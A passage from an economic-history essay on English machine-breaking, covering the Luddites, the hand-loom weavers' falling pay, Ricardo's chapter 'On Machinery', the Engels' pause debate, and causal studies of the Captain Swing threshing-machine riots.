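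Much of the remaining evidence came from paid spies, who had an incentive to report plots. The oath was also less sinister than it looked, since cloth-finishers joining their trade society in 1802 had sworn a very similar one. The historian Malcolm Thomis denied that the Luddites had any real tie to radical politics. John Dinwiddy later took a middle position that has lasted better. He found that industrial and political protest became entangled in the later stages in Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire, but found no sign of this in the East Midlands. The order of events in Yorkshire supports him, since arms raids became common there only after Rawfolds, when the croppers had run out of machines they could reach. Many of them probably turned to revolution only late in the campaign.

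Randall's explanation best accounts for the differences between regions. He argues that for most of the eighteenth century, riots were part of how workers and employers negotiated. Workers broke things and petitioned, magistrates pressed employers, and the two sides settled on terms close to custom. By 1811 Parliament and many manufacturers had come to favour free markets, and nobody in authority was prepared to take part in such negotiations. Henson called his opponents "Dr Smith's Disciples", after the economist Adam Smith. The knitters still hoped for help from the law, and their letters used legal language and offered terms. The croppers, who had lost their case in 1809, mostly wrote threats.

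Historians disagree about how widely knitters shared this faith in the law. Randall notes that the knitters' petition of 1812 gathered over 10,000 signatures within days, and infers that workers in general supported the legal campaign. But according to Roberts, Nottingham supplied 2,629 names and the rest of the county only 2,078, though about three-quarters of the county's frames were outside the town. If both totals are right, more than half the signatures came from other counties. Support for the petition seems to have been weakest in the villages where men broke the most frames.

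Roberts therefore looks to village life for an explanation. Only 16 of the 123 frame-breaking episodes in Nottinghamshire happened in Nottingham. Outside the town, knitters worked on the ground floor of detached cottages, close to woods and far from the nearest constable, so raiders could get in and escape easily. Nearly a quarter of all the incidents he counted were something other than frame-breaking, and half of those were arson. He connects these other incidents with the loss of other ways to get by. Landowners had enclosed 84,475 acres of the county between 1787 and 1810, turning common land into private fields. Knitters in the coarser branches, about two-thirds of the trade, earned around seven shillings a week when a large loaf cost more than a shilling.

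Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task–scapes' in 1812* gives a similar picture of the West Riding, using the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, who farmed near Horbury. In April 1812 his neighbours took down their threshing machines for fear of the Luddites. Tomlinson thought this foolish, but he still sat up one night with a loaded gun to guard his corn stacks. On 10 May arsonists burned a barn at Soothill with a threshing machine in it. Nobody ever identified them, and Navickas admits that the case for a rural Luddism remains impressionistic. Local studies like this explain where and how people attacked better than they explain why the movement began when it did.

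Jones makes the most hostile case, arguing that the Luddites were defending a relatively privileged position, as the old guilds had, at the expense of everyone who would benefit from cheaper cloth. According to a University of Cambridge (2012) summary of his research, there were no more than a couple of thousand Luddites in an industry that employed a million, and most of their raids involved four to ten men.

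This is a fair description of the croppers, who served seven-year apprenticeships and had one of the strongest craft unions outside London. It does not fit a knitter on seven shillings a week or the Lancashire crowds. The crowd at Edgley alone was larger than Jones's total for the whole movement. The size of the raiding parties is also a poor measure of support, since rewards worth years of a knitter's wages went unclaimed for months. According to Randall, neither of the men killed at Rawfolds was a cropper, and the dead at Middleton included a baker, a joiner and a glazier.

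Jones adds that the machines freed workers for other industries and made textiles cheaper. That was true for the country in the long run, but he offers no evidence that the croppers found equally good work, and the hand spinners' experience suggests that they may not have.

### Machines, war and the price of bread

Binfield thinks machinery was not the main cause of the Luddites' anger, because the movement faded once the government withdrew the Orders in Council, food became cheaper and some employers made concessions. He also credits the soldiers and spies with ending it. The economic explanation fits the dates badly in the North, where machine-breaking had largely stopped by the end of April 1812. In May wheat still cost 126 shillings a quarter, double its average in the 1790s. Armed guards and the defences of the big mills explain the timing much better than cheaper bread does.

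Trade and prices explain the start of the attacks better than new machinery does. Horsfall ran his shearing frames for almost five years before anybody attacked a frame in Yorkshire, and some Nottingham hosiers had long used wide knitting frames. By April 1812 Yorkshire merchants had more than £1 million worth of unsold cloth.

The slump helped to spread the machines, so the two were not really rival causes. The slump forced small cloth-finishers to buy shearing frames they did not want, and it drove hosiers towards cheap cut-up stockings. Lancashire had calmed after 1779 because displaced spinners' families could turn to weaving, but the slump left a worker who lost his trade in 1812 with little other work. High food prices made even a short time without wages dangerous.

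The importance of machinery as a cause differed by region. Yorkshire Luddism would not have happened without shearing frames, whatever the price of bread. In Nottinghamshire the central issue was pay, which hosiers pushed down partly by using wide frames. In Lancashire hunger brought out the crowds, and many of them attacked power looms.

### Machine-breaking before 1811 and the word "Luddite"

Workers had been breaking machines for well over a century when the Luddite attacks began. In 1675 silk weavers in Spitalfields, London, spent four days destroying looms that supposedly let one man do the work of nearly twenty. In 1710 London knitters broke the frames of an employer who had taken on too many apprentices. In 1778, after Parliament refused to regulate their trade, Nottingham's knitters wrecked about 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, who had given evidence against them. Cotton workers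 attacked spinning machines around the same time.

The Luddites broke machines on a larger scale than earlier protesters and, more importantly, gave others a name to use. In the usual story, Ned Lud was a knitter's apprentice who flattened his frame with a hammer when his master told him to "square his needles", meaning to adjust it. Griffin traces the name to a man who broke frames in Leicester in 1779, after whom local people called any machine-breaker a Ludd. Once the Luddite attacks began, newspapers spread the name around the country within months. In May 1812 a Gloucestershire clothier received a threat signed "E. LUD", written by a fifteen-year-old employee.

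"Luddite" was at first slang for a person who broke machines, and the *Leeds Mercury* defined it that way for its readers early in 1812. People soon began to debate whether the Luddites were simply mistaken. In 1816 William Cobbett, the best-known radical journalist of the day, argued in *A Letter to the Luddites* that there could be no solid objection to machinery, because employers who saved on wages would spend the money elsewhere. By 1831 his view had changed considerably.

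Randall blames Victorian pride in industry for the later meaning of "Luddite", someone blindly hostile to anything new. Hobsbawm writes that Manchester's manufacturers liked to see themselves as heroes as well as businessmen, and that writers who admired them exaggerated the riots they had faced. Socialist historians of the late nineteenth century, who favoured peaceful negotiation, had little sympathy for the Luddites either. As late as 1950 a respected historian called the movement "pointless" and "frenzied". Today "Luddite" is a common insult for anyone reluctant to use a new device. But in December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* had reported that the frame-breakers objected to the bad stockings made on the frames, not to any novelty in the frames themselves.

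## The hand-loom weavers and Ricardo's change of mind, 1806–1850

A year after rioters burned the loom factory at Westhoughton, Britain had only about 2,400 power looms, while some 212,000 people wove cotton by hand. The hand weavers' pay had already been falling for years, and most of the fall came before power looms could have caused it. Their decline still became the best-known case of a machine ruining a trade, and it may have helped to persuade David Ricardo that machinery could harm workers.

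### Pay, weavers and looms

The usual source for weavers' pay is a series that the statistician George Wood published in 1910. Acemoglu and Johnson present it alongside counts of weavers and looms. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives the number of weavers in 1850.

| Year | Weekly pay of a hand-loom weaver | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
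| 1806 | 240d. | 184,000 | Very few |
| 1813 | – | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 99d. | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 75d. | 240,000 | – |
| 1833–34 | – | 250,000 | At least 100,000 |
| 1850 | – | 43,000 | – |

In 1806 a weaver earned about twice as much as a cotton factory worker. Factory pay then hardly changed, but weavers' pay fell, and by 1820 they earned about a fifth less than factory workers. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of provisions around 1800, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, and 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

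These averages cover people who earned very different amounts, because merchants paid by the piece. Weavers seem to have worked longer as rates fell, up to 14 or 16 hours a day by the 1830s, so rates fell even further than weekly earnings. Much of the testimony came from weavers who were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but the Hammonds found the same conditions described in reports by people with no sympathy for the weavers.

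### Why pay fell before the looms spread

Hand-loom weavers' weekly pay fell by 165 pence between 1806 and 1830, and 141 pence of that fall, about 85%, had happened by 1820. There were 14,150 power looms in 1820. Even if each did the work of two hand weavers, they would have replaced about 28,000 people in a trade of 240,000. On the same assumption, power looms would have replaced 200,000 by 1833, and by then they were also faster. Power looms can therefore explain why weavers' pay kept falling in the 1820s and never recovered, but only a small part of the earlier collapse.

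Easy entry explains more of the fall in pay. Weaving was cheap to take up, and the high pay of the golden age had drawn people in. People kept joining after pay began to fall, and the trade gained 56,000 weavers between 1806 and 1820. With nothing to keep newcomers out, weaving would probably have lost its pay advantage even without the power loom.

Average pay across the whole cotton industry fell from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 150 in 1815 and 108 in 1820. More than half of the fall came before the end of the war with France, but peace made things worse. Ricardo wrote that peace leaves a country with more workers than it can employ, because former soldiers and sailors compete for other jobs and push wages down. The economist J. R. McCulloch blamed the sudden loss of Britain's wartime commercial monopoly.

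Weavers had asked the state to stop their wages from falling, but in 1808 the House of Commons rejected a bill to set a minimum wage for cotton weavers, and a strike followed that year. The rejection removed one possible check on the fall in wages but did not cause it. A legal minimum would have been hard to enforce in hundreds of thousands of cottages, where a hungry family could always accept less. It would also have made hand-woven cloth more expensive and power looms more attractive to manufacturers, so it might have given weavers a few better years but brought the factories sooner.

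### Why the weavers stayed

The number of hand-loom weavers did not fall until the mid-1830s. The historian David Landes attributed this to the obstinacy of men who would not trade their independence for factory discipline. His explanation has some merit, since weavers valued the freedom of working at home and many people still thought of factories as workhouses for pauper children.

But weavers had few other ways to earn a living. The power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and they mostly hired women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Spinning was already mechanised, and enclosure had made it harder to return to living off the land. According to the historian Duncan Bythell, weavers left the trade slowly until factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts from the 1820s. Factory owners in some districts also agreed not to hire workers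 who had left another local employer.

The final collapse was quick. The number of hand-loom weavers fell by about 200,000 between 1834 and 1850, more than old age and death can explain, so many must have left once there was other work.

### How the golden age made the power loom pay

Robert Allen (2016) reverses the usual order of events in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, arguing that weavers' high pay made the power loom worth developing. Edmund Cartwright had spent about £30,000 on his looms without making a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport did better with a loom he patented in 1803, but it carried the thread across the cloth only about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed 65.

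Horrocks's loom could compete for three reasons. Factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, longer than a weaver normally worked at home. Women operated it for less than a hand weaver earned. Another Stockport inventor, Thomas Johnson, had devised a machine that stiffened the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they went on the loom, so one weaver with an assistant could mind two looms.

Allen calculated the profits of a mill with 100 looms, which cost about £4,500 to build and equip, at the average prices of 1800 to 1814. Investors expected a return of 10% to 15%. With Johnson's machine, the loom had to make 36 to 38 passes a minute to earn that much, almost exactly the speed at which it came into use. Allen then repeated the calculation assuming that weavers had never earned more than building labourers. Hand-woven cloth would have been cheaper, at 249 pence a piece instead of 279,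 and a power loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to compete. Looms did not reach that speed until around 1820. Without the golden age, an inventor would have had to pay for years of further development before selling any looms.

Ireland provides a test of the argument. Power looms built for cotton could weave linen with small changes, and Ulster's manufacturers knew about them, but in the 1840s they still used hand-loom weavers because labour was so cheap. The famine then killed or drove out much of the population, wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began to adopt power looms.

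The timing is less convincing at the start. By Allen's own estimates, weavers earned about the same as labourers in the late 1780s and early 1790s. Cartwright had already spent most of his money by then, and Horrocks began work in 1795. High pay probably did not prompt either man to start inventing, though it may well have determined whether a slow, clumsy loom was profitable. Horrocks's loom was barely profitable, which would explain why there were so few of them ten years later.

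Allen's reasoning also helps to explain why hand weaving lasted so long. Once weavers' pay had collapsed, a power loom had to be much better to be worth buying, so hand weavers kept their work until the looms had improved enough. Improvements raised the looms' speed to about 76 passes a minute in 1822 and about 100 by 1836.

### Ricardo's reversal

Ricardo had been sure that workers gained from machinery, and he said so in print in 1815. In 1817 the pamphleteer John Barton wrote to him that machines could reduce the demand for labour, but Ricardo rejected the argument. In 1819, newly elected to Parliament, he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour.

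In January 1820 McCulloch, a Scottish follower of Ricardo, published an article that took up some of Barton's ideas. He wrote that investing in machines lowered wages at first, although he expected workers to gain in the end. According to Ishii's *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2018), Ricardo answered in March that any such fall would correct itself, because other employers would have no reason to buy the machine once labour was cheaper. This persuaded McCulloch, who argued in a March 1821 article that no improvement in machinery could reduce the demand for labour.

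Two months later the third edition of Ricardo's *Principles* went on sale with a new chapter, "On Machinery", which took the opposite view. McCulloch complained bitterly, and Ricardo replied that his new conclusions were "as demonstrable as any of the truths of geometry". In a letter of 30 June 1821 he added that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour.

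### The example in "On Machinery"

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo traced his mistake to assuming that whatever raised a country's net income must also raise its gross income. Net income is the rent and profit that landlords and capitalists receive, while gross income is everything the country produces, including the food and goods that support workers.

Ricardo's example is a capitalist who farms and also makes other necessities. The capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and necessities, which he uses to pay his workers. In an ordinary year they produce £15,000 worth of these goods. He consumes £2,000 as profit, 10% of his capital, and has £13,000 left to pay them again.

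One year he has half of them build a machine. He pays the same wages, but the other half produce only £7,500 of necessities.

| | Ordinary year | Year the machine is built | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine built | – | £7,500 | – |
| Profit consumed | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

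In Ricardo's example, the capitalist is as rich as before, because a machine worth £7,500 has replaced part of his stock of food. He still makes £2,000 a year, so he does not care that total output has halved. But he can now employ only about 42% of his former workers. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

The capitalist's profit in money is the same with or without the machine. Ricardo argued that he would still install it because machinery makes goods cheaper, so his profit would buy more. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, rebuilt the example with modern theory and found a stronger reason. Their farmer installs the machine because he expects an extra profit, but once it is in use his landlord takes that profit in higher rent. Ricardo's figures are then exactly right, provided that the machine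 does not suit the poorest land in cultivation. Ricardo also extended the example to a cloth manufacturer, where it holds only under much narrower conditions.

Ricardo himself softened the argument. He had imagined a sudden invention, but real ones spread gradually and mostly affected how people invested new savings. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and eventually hire more workers. He also warned against discouraging machinery, because capital would then move abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

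Ricardo's example fits the weavers poorly because its workers suffer from a fall in total output, whereas the cotton trade was growing rapidly. Britain imported about 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1790s and 300 million in the early 1830s. The task model better describes the later stage of the weavers' decline, since it allows output to rise while the workers whose tasks machines take over lose income. Ricardo saw that profit and employment need not move together, though he relied on an unusual case to prove it.

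### Why he changed his mind and what he meant

Acemoglu and Johnson think that events changed Ricardo's mind. He sat on a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws from 1819 and must have heard how many workers could not live on their wages. Weavers' protests peaked in 1818 and 1819. In August 1819, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, soldiers broke up a meeting in Manchester of perhaps 60,000 people who wanted parliamentary reform. Many of the weavers' grievances had helped prompt the meeting.

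Ricardo's letters suggest a later date. In March 1820 he was still telling McCulloch that machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour". Liberty Fund's *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy* traces the change through his papers. In the autumn of 1820 he was writing notes on a new book by his friend and rival Thomas Malthus. The book quoted Barton, and Ricardo's comments came close to Barton's position. He wrote that if capital took the form of machinery there would be little extra demand for labour, and wondered what would happen if horses did most of men's work. At about the same time a dinner guest, John Mallet, objected to the common opinion on machinery, and Ricardo later told Mallet that this had led him to reconsider. He had apparently not changed his view by the end of November, but Malthus knew by the following March that he had.

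An argument among economists therefore seems more likely to have changed Ricardo's mind. The new chapter quotes Barton with approval and does not mention weavers or power looms. The distress of the time may still have made Ricardo more willing to consider an argument he had dismissed in 1817.

People have disagreed about the chapter's meaning ever since. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, finds opposite messages in it. Malthus and McCulloch thought it supported workers who opposed machinery, while John Stuart Mill and the twentieth-century economist John Hicks read it as an answer to those workers. According to *Ricardo and Morishima on Machinery* (2009), Michio Morishima went further and claimed the chapter shows that machinery does not create unemployment. Others thought Ricardo had made a mistake. Knut Wicksell argued that a competitive economy would not let total output fall when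 its capacity to produce had risen. Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo on this point, though he thought the unemployment would be temporary. Ricardo probably meant his qualifications literally, and believed that machinery could do real damage for a time but that a country should adopt it anyway.

McCulloch's reply became the standard case for machinery. If an invention cut the price of cotton goods by nine-tenths, he argued, people would buy far more cotton or spend the money they saved on something else, and either way the displaced workers would find jobs once they had time to move. This is the productivity effect. McCulloch blamed the distress of the period on taxes, the Corn Laws (which restricted grain imports) and the aftermath of the war. He may have been right about the economy as a whole, but weavers needed most of a working life to move to other jobs.

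### Engels' pause

Economic historians have long disputed whether other workers gained while the weavers lost. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, gave the pessimists their best-known figures. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose 46% and real wages only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose 90% and real wages 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

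Allen explains the lag in wages by a shortage of capital, without assuming exploitation. Industrial growth needed factories, houses and other capital, and employers could not easily use more labour instead, so the owners of capital took a growing share of income. They invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital to go with the new technology and wages began to keep up with output. When Allen simulated the economy on these assumptions, wages took off at about the right date, although he had not built the date into the model.

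Other estimates of wage growth over the same sixty years, which Crafts collects, are higher.

| Series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein, which Allen quotes | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

The differences come partly from the prices of what workers bought and partly from the wages themselves. Clark thinks workers gained more than anybody else from the Industrial Revolution. Allen is not convinced by Clark's figures for wages or national output, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf. Working hours also complicate the comparison. Humphries and Weisdorf argue, in research quoted in the Adam Smith Institute's *We’re sorry but we don’t actually believe this*, that longer working years drove Britain's early growth.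 If so, some of the gain in yearly income was payment for more work.

Crafts challenges Allen on different grounds. He keeps Allen's wage series but uses newer estimates of national output, and finds that between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose 44% and real wages 27%, a much narrower gap than Allen's. He also argues that Allen used the wrong prices to work out labour's share of income. Workers spent much of their money on food, while Britain produced a great deal of cotton cloth, whose price was falling fast. Wages that bought little more food could therefore still keep pace with the value of what workers made. Crafts estimates that labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 59% in 1840, whereas Allen estimated that it fell from 56% to 49%.

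For Crafts, the main puzzle is how slowly productivity grew. Steam power added almost nothing to it before 1830. Britain's population grew by more than 1% a year between 1770 and 1820, which in earlier centuries would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise in them was good by past standards. This weakens the claim that machines impoverished workers in general. It is still consistent with the ruin of the weavers, which Crafts accepts, because a national average can hold steady while one large trade collapses.

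Historians disagree less about when real wages began to recover than about how large the recovery was. Clark's series turns upward in the 1810s, and the others in the 1820s or 1830s. Nearly everyone agrees that real wages rose steadily from the later 1830s. On the pessimists' figures, somebody who started work in 1800 waited almost forty years for a steady rise. Cotton factory workers saw little improvement until about 1850, and hand-loom weavers never recovered. In 1770 the weavers had earned about as much as Lancashire building labourers, but by mid-century the labourers earned three or four times as much.

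### New tasks and bargaining power

Acemoglu and Johnson argue from these decades that workers shared in the gains from new technology only when it created tasks for them and they had the power to claim part of the profit. In the early nineteenth century they had neither. Fewer than one adult man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. New tasks became important with the railways in the 1830s and widespread only after about 1850, when industry needed more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. Voting rights and trade unions spread in the same period, and wages rose with productivity.

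The claim about new tasks holds up fairly well, though it may date them too late. Crafts notes that the number of lower-middle-class families grew from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, and their share of all families rose from 8.6% to 15.4%. He takes this as a sign that new kinds of work were already multiplying, which would help explain why wages began to rise in the 1830s.

Bargaining power explains the recovery in wages less easily. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, decades before most working men could vote. Allen's model, which includes no unions or politics, produces the same turning point from investment alone. Both explanations may be partly right, since unions could have raised wages further once employers were competing for workers.

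The weavers' history is the hardest evidence for the bargaining argument to explain. In the golden age they had no vote and no legal right to bargain together, yet they earned two or three times a labourer's pay because merchants could not find enough people to weave their yarn. Acemoglu and Johnson could fairly answer that scarcity is itself a kind of power. But weavers could not keep that power, since every rise in their pay attracted more weavers and made the power loom a better investment.

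## Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots, 1830–1832

Hand spinning had provided many rural women with a winter income, as threshing did for their husbands. After the harvest, labourers beat the grain loose from its husks with a flail, a stick that swings from the end of a long handle. The work lasted for months, at a time of year when there was little other farm work. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), an economic study of the riots, cites an estimate that threshing supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. A Canterbury landowner said that his parish had 23 barns, where at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May.

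Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but later ones were better and cheaper, and farmers bought them faster after 1810. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. Women and boys could do the work that remained. Cheap yarn had created work in weaving, but cheaper threshing did not make the harvest bigger, so it created hardly any new work for the men the machines replaced.

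In parish returns from 1834, unemployment averaged 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and the gap was about two points wider where threshing machines had spread. Summer unemployment was the same with or without them. The two-point difference is small compared with the loss of half a winter's income, but it may understate the machines' effect, because rioters had destroyed hundreds of them by 1834 and a man with a few days' work a week may not have counted as unemployed.

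Farmers may not have gained much either. Oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand, so early machines saved money only on wheat. Parishes also had to support their own poor, so farmers who bought a machine might then pay through local taxes to support the men it replaced. William Cobbett, who had defended machinery to the Luddites in 1816, made much the same point in 1831. Griffin quotes his view that the threshing machine was "by no means a profitable concern" and that labourers might as well do the threshing as be set to useless work on half-empty stomachs.

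### From threats to riots

Labourers had objected to the machines from the start. In 1791 a farmer named Patterson, in the village of Wimbledon, offered to thresh his neighbours' grain on his new machine, and local men threatened revenge. In April 1816, when nearly a third of a million discharged soldiers were coming home to look for work, crowds broke threshing machines near Colchester in Essex and at Gedding in Suffolk. At Gedding they also broke mole ploughs, which saved labour in draining fields. In March 1822 labourers destroyed or dismantled at least twenty threshing machines in four days around Diss in Norfolk. Some farmers sided with the labourers, because small farmers could not afford a machine and had to compete with large farmers who could. Griffin describes a small farmer named Goose who bribed men to break a machine at Ditchingham.

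The first attack of 1830 came on 24 August at Wingmore, a hamlet near Elham in Kent. The group of 23 or 24 men included craftsmen and small farmers as well as labourers. They had warned local farmers to stop using their machines, and they attacked those who refused. Four weeks passed before magistrates met to discuss the attacks. The court that tried the men could have transported them for seven years, but it gaoled them for four days because it feared reprisals. Labourers elsewhere took the sentence as a sign that the Elham men had been right, and the attacks spread.

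In October two people near Dover received threatening letters signed "Swing". Captain Swing, like General Ludd, was imaginary. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) traces the name to the swinging stick of the flail. Protesters soon had other demands. Around Maidstone, two shoemakers active in radical politics led crowds from village to village to ask for higher wages. Elsewhere people wanted better poor relief or lower tithes, the payments farmers owed to the Church. One of the Elham men reportedly said they would deal with the parsons the next year and the statesmen the year after.

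The riots were the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, though Horn, using older research, counts about half as many incidents. They included arson, looting and attacks on officials. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put down many of the protests. Voth and Caprettini (2017) write in *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of the 2020 study, that most were over by April 1831 and that the return of farm work that spring did much to end them.

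Courts passed 252 death sentences. According to Horn, the authorities executed nineteen people, transported more than 200 machine-breakers to Australia and imprisoned nearly 650 people. The rioters had threatened and robbed many people but killed hardly anyone.

### Did the machines cause the riots?

Historians have also blamed bad weather, a poor harvest, Irish migrant workers, failures of poor relief, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), a summary of the study, Voth compares the riots to a forest fire, arguing that somebody will always throw a match, so the useful question is why the forest was dry.

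Nobody had kept a record of who owned threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for advertisements that mentioned one. Some advertised a farm for sale or rent with its machine, and others listed a manufacturer's customers. Together with machines named in Board of Agriculture surveys, they found about 600. Of the 9,674 parishes they compared in England and Wales, 26.1% of those where they had found a machine had a riot between 1830 and 1832, compared with 13.6% of the others.

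Some of this gap is to be expected, since people could break threshing machines only where there were some. But the earlier version of the study counted attacks on threshing machines separately from arson and other protests, and both kinds were more common where there were machines. After allowing for population, the share of people who worked on farms, distance from Elham and a few other differences, Caprettini and Voth found that each extra machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

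This simple estimate could be wrong for three reasons. Farmers who feared their labourers may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Parishes with machines may have differed from others in unmeasured ways. Most machines also never appeared in newspaper advertisements. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had ever had one advertised.

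### What the soil shows

To deal with these problems, Caprettini and Voth used instrumental variables, a method which requires a factor that affects how many machines a place has but does not affect riots in any other way. They used soil type, because labourers' anger could discourage a farmer from buying machines but could not change his soil. Heavy clay in Britain was hard to work, so farmers there grew less wheat. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, so these farmers also bought fewer of them. If parishes with less clay had more riots only because they had more machines, the difference measures the machines' effect on riots.

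A parish entirely on heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.4 riots per machine. Published estimates range from 6.4 to 6.6, at least sixteen times the simple estimate.

The economists give three reasons for the difference. The soil method avoids the distortion caused by nervous farmers, and machines missing from the data lower the simple estimate. The soil method also measures the effect in parishes where soil decided whether farmers bought machines. These were major wheat-growing parishes that employed many people in summer, so a machine there could leave many men idle in winter.

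The larger figure still cannot be right for every recorded machine, because 600 machines at 6.4 riots each would make about 3,800 riots, more than there were. Unrecorded machines probably explain much of this, because they raise the soil estimate as well as lowering the simple one. If advertisements revealed only about one machine in nine, as the 320 attacked parishes suggest, the shortfall of machines in clay parishes was about nine times what the records show. The effect would then be roughly 0.7 riots per machine. This correction is crude, but the result is believable and about twice the simple estimate.

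A more serious doubt is whether soil affected riots only through machines. Wheat parishes needed many hands at harvest and few in winter, and a bad wheat crop would have hurt them even without threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth answer that clay and wheat parishes spent similar amounts on poor relief and had similar levels of unrest before 1830. The comparison with earlier unrest is a weak test, because they found only 679 incidents in the seventy years before Swing. A stronger check found that the result would stay statistically significant unless about three-quarters of the link between soil and riots came from something other than machines. The evidence that threshing machines helped cause the riots is therefore good, though the number of riots per machine is very uncertain. The study could not measure anger about poor relief or Irish workers, so it cannot rank machines against those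 causes.

### Factory towns and common land

Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes into two halves by their distance from the nearest of fifteen manufacturing centres, and found that the link between threshing machines and riots was a third as strong in the nearer half as in the further one. Men near these centres who lost threshing work could more easily look for jobs in a growing town, much as spinners' families in Lancashire had turned to weaving after 1779. Further away, moving was riskier, because a parish had no duty to support outsiders.

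Enclosure strengthened the link between threshing machines and riots. The link was strong in districts where landowners had enclosed a lot of land by 1820, and much weaker where they had enclosed little. Before enclosure, many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep on common land. Without animals, a family had nothing to fall back on when it lost its winter wage.

Both comparisons use the simple estimate, because the soil method became unreliable for smaller groups of parishes. Factory towns and enclosed land also lay in particular regions, which differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth call these results only suggestive, but the results fit the earlier waves well.

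### Did the riots keep machines away?

Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers, who had the least power of all the machine-breakers, had the most success. Their wage rises soon disappeared, but threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Farmers, who often disliked the machines too, may deserve some of the credit. Near Hindon in Wiltshire, farmers put their machines outside for the crowd to break. So many magistrates advised farmers to give up threshing machines that Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, reminded them that machines deserved the same legal protection as other property.

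The working paper by Voth and Caprettini, which first appeared in 2017, seemed to confirm and extend Hobsbawm's claim. In a September 2019 revision, the economists searched newspapers from eight years between 1832 and 1853 for threshing and mowing machines, and recorded where every holder of a new British patent lived between 1813 and 1843. A parish about 32 kilometres from the machine-breaking, the average distance, later had 42% more of the machines and a third more inventors than a parish where it had happened. According to the paper's summary, adoption and patenting had slowed "for decades".

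Caprettini and Voth left both results out of the article they published in 2020. They do not say why, though the reason may only be the journal's short format. The evidence also had weaknesses. The patent records ended about a decade after the riots, too soon to show an effect lasting decades. Landlords in riotous districts might have kept their threshing machines but stopped mentioning them in advertisements, for fear of attracting another crowd. The slowdown is plausible, and Hobsbawm's account supports it for threshing machines, but the 42% is not an established finding.

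Violence delayed some other machines as well. Griffin reports that riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of general use there until the late 1780s. Lancashire weavers smashed about 1,000 power looms in three days in April 1826, but the number in use kept rising.

The difference probably lies in how much employers stood to gain from the machines. A cotton manufacturer without power looms would eventually lose his trade to competitors who had them, and he could pay guards to protect a mill. The threshing machine saved a farmer money only on wheat, and only if he ignored the cost of keeping idle men through the winter. His barns and corn stacks stood in open country, where one person could burn them at night, so for many farmers the machine was not worth the risk.

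### Machine-breaking in France

The largest outbreak of machine breaking outside Britain came during the French Revolution. On 14 July 1789, as crowds in Paris stormed the Bastille, workers in Rouen destroyed the spinning machines in a cotton factory. The encyclopedia article *Machine Breaking* lists similar attacks over the next few years by wool and cotton workers in Lille and Troyes and by cutlery workers in Saint-Étienne. More followed under Napoleon in the cloth towns of Sedan, Vienne and Limoux, and after 1815 shearmen in the south fought the same kind of machinery that the croppers of Yorkshire had fought.

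Horn argues that this violence held back French industry more than the Luddites held back England's. British governments did not face a revolution, so they could send thousands of soldiers to defend manufacturers. French employers had seen a crowd bring down a government, and Horn thinks fear of a "threat from below" discouraged them from buying machines for years.

Other historians attribute the French attacks to the general excitement of the Revolution and see little special hatred of machines. Horn could still be right, because an employer whose factory had burned down would have been cautious whatever the crowd's motive. A harder problem for his argument is that the Revolution also brought war, inflation and disrupted trade, any of which could have discouraged employers from adopting new machinery.

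## Factory machinery and organised labour, 1850–1914

After 1850 British workers rarely rioted against machines, though machines continued to take over skilled trades. Parliament had lifted its ban on unions in 1824, and in 1871 it gave their funds legal protection. Workers who objected to a machine could now strike against it, or bargain over who would run it and for what wage. Governments also kept much better records. The British census recorded people's occupations every ten years, and in the 1890s American officials measured how long it took to make the same goods by hand and by machine.

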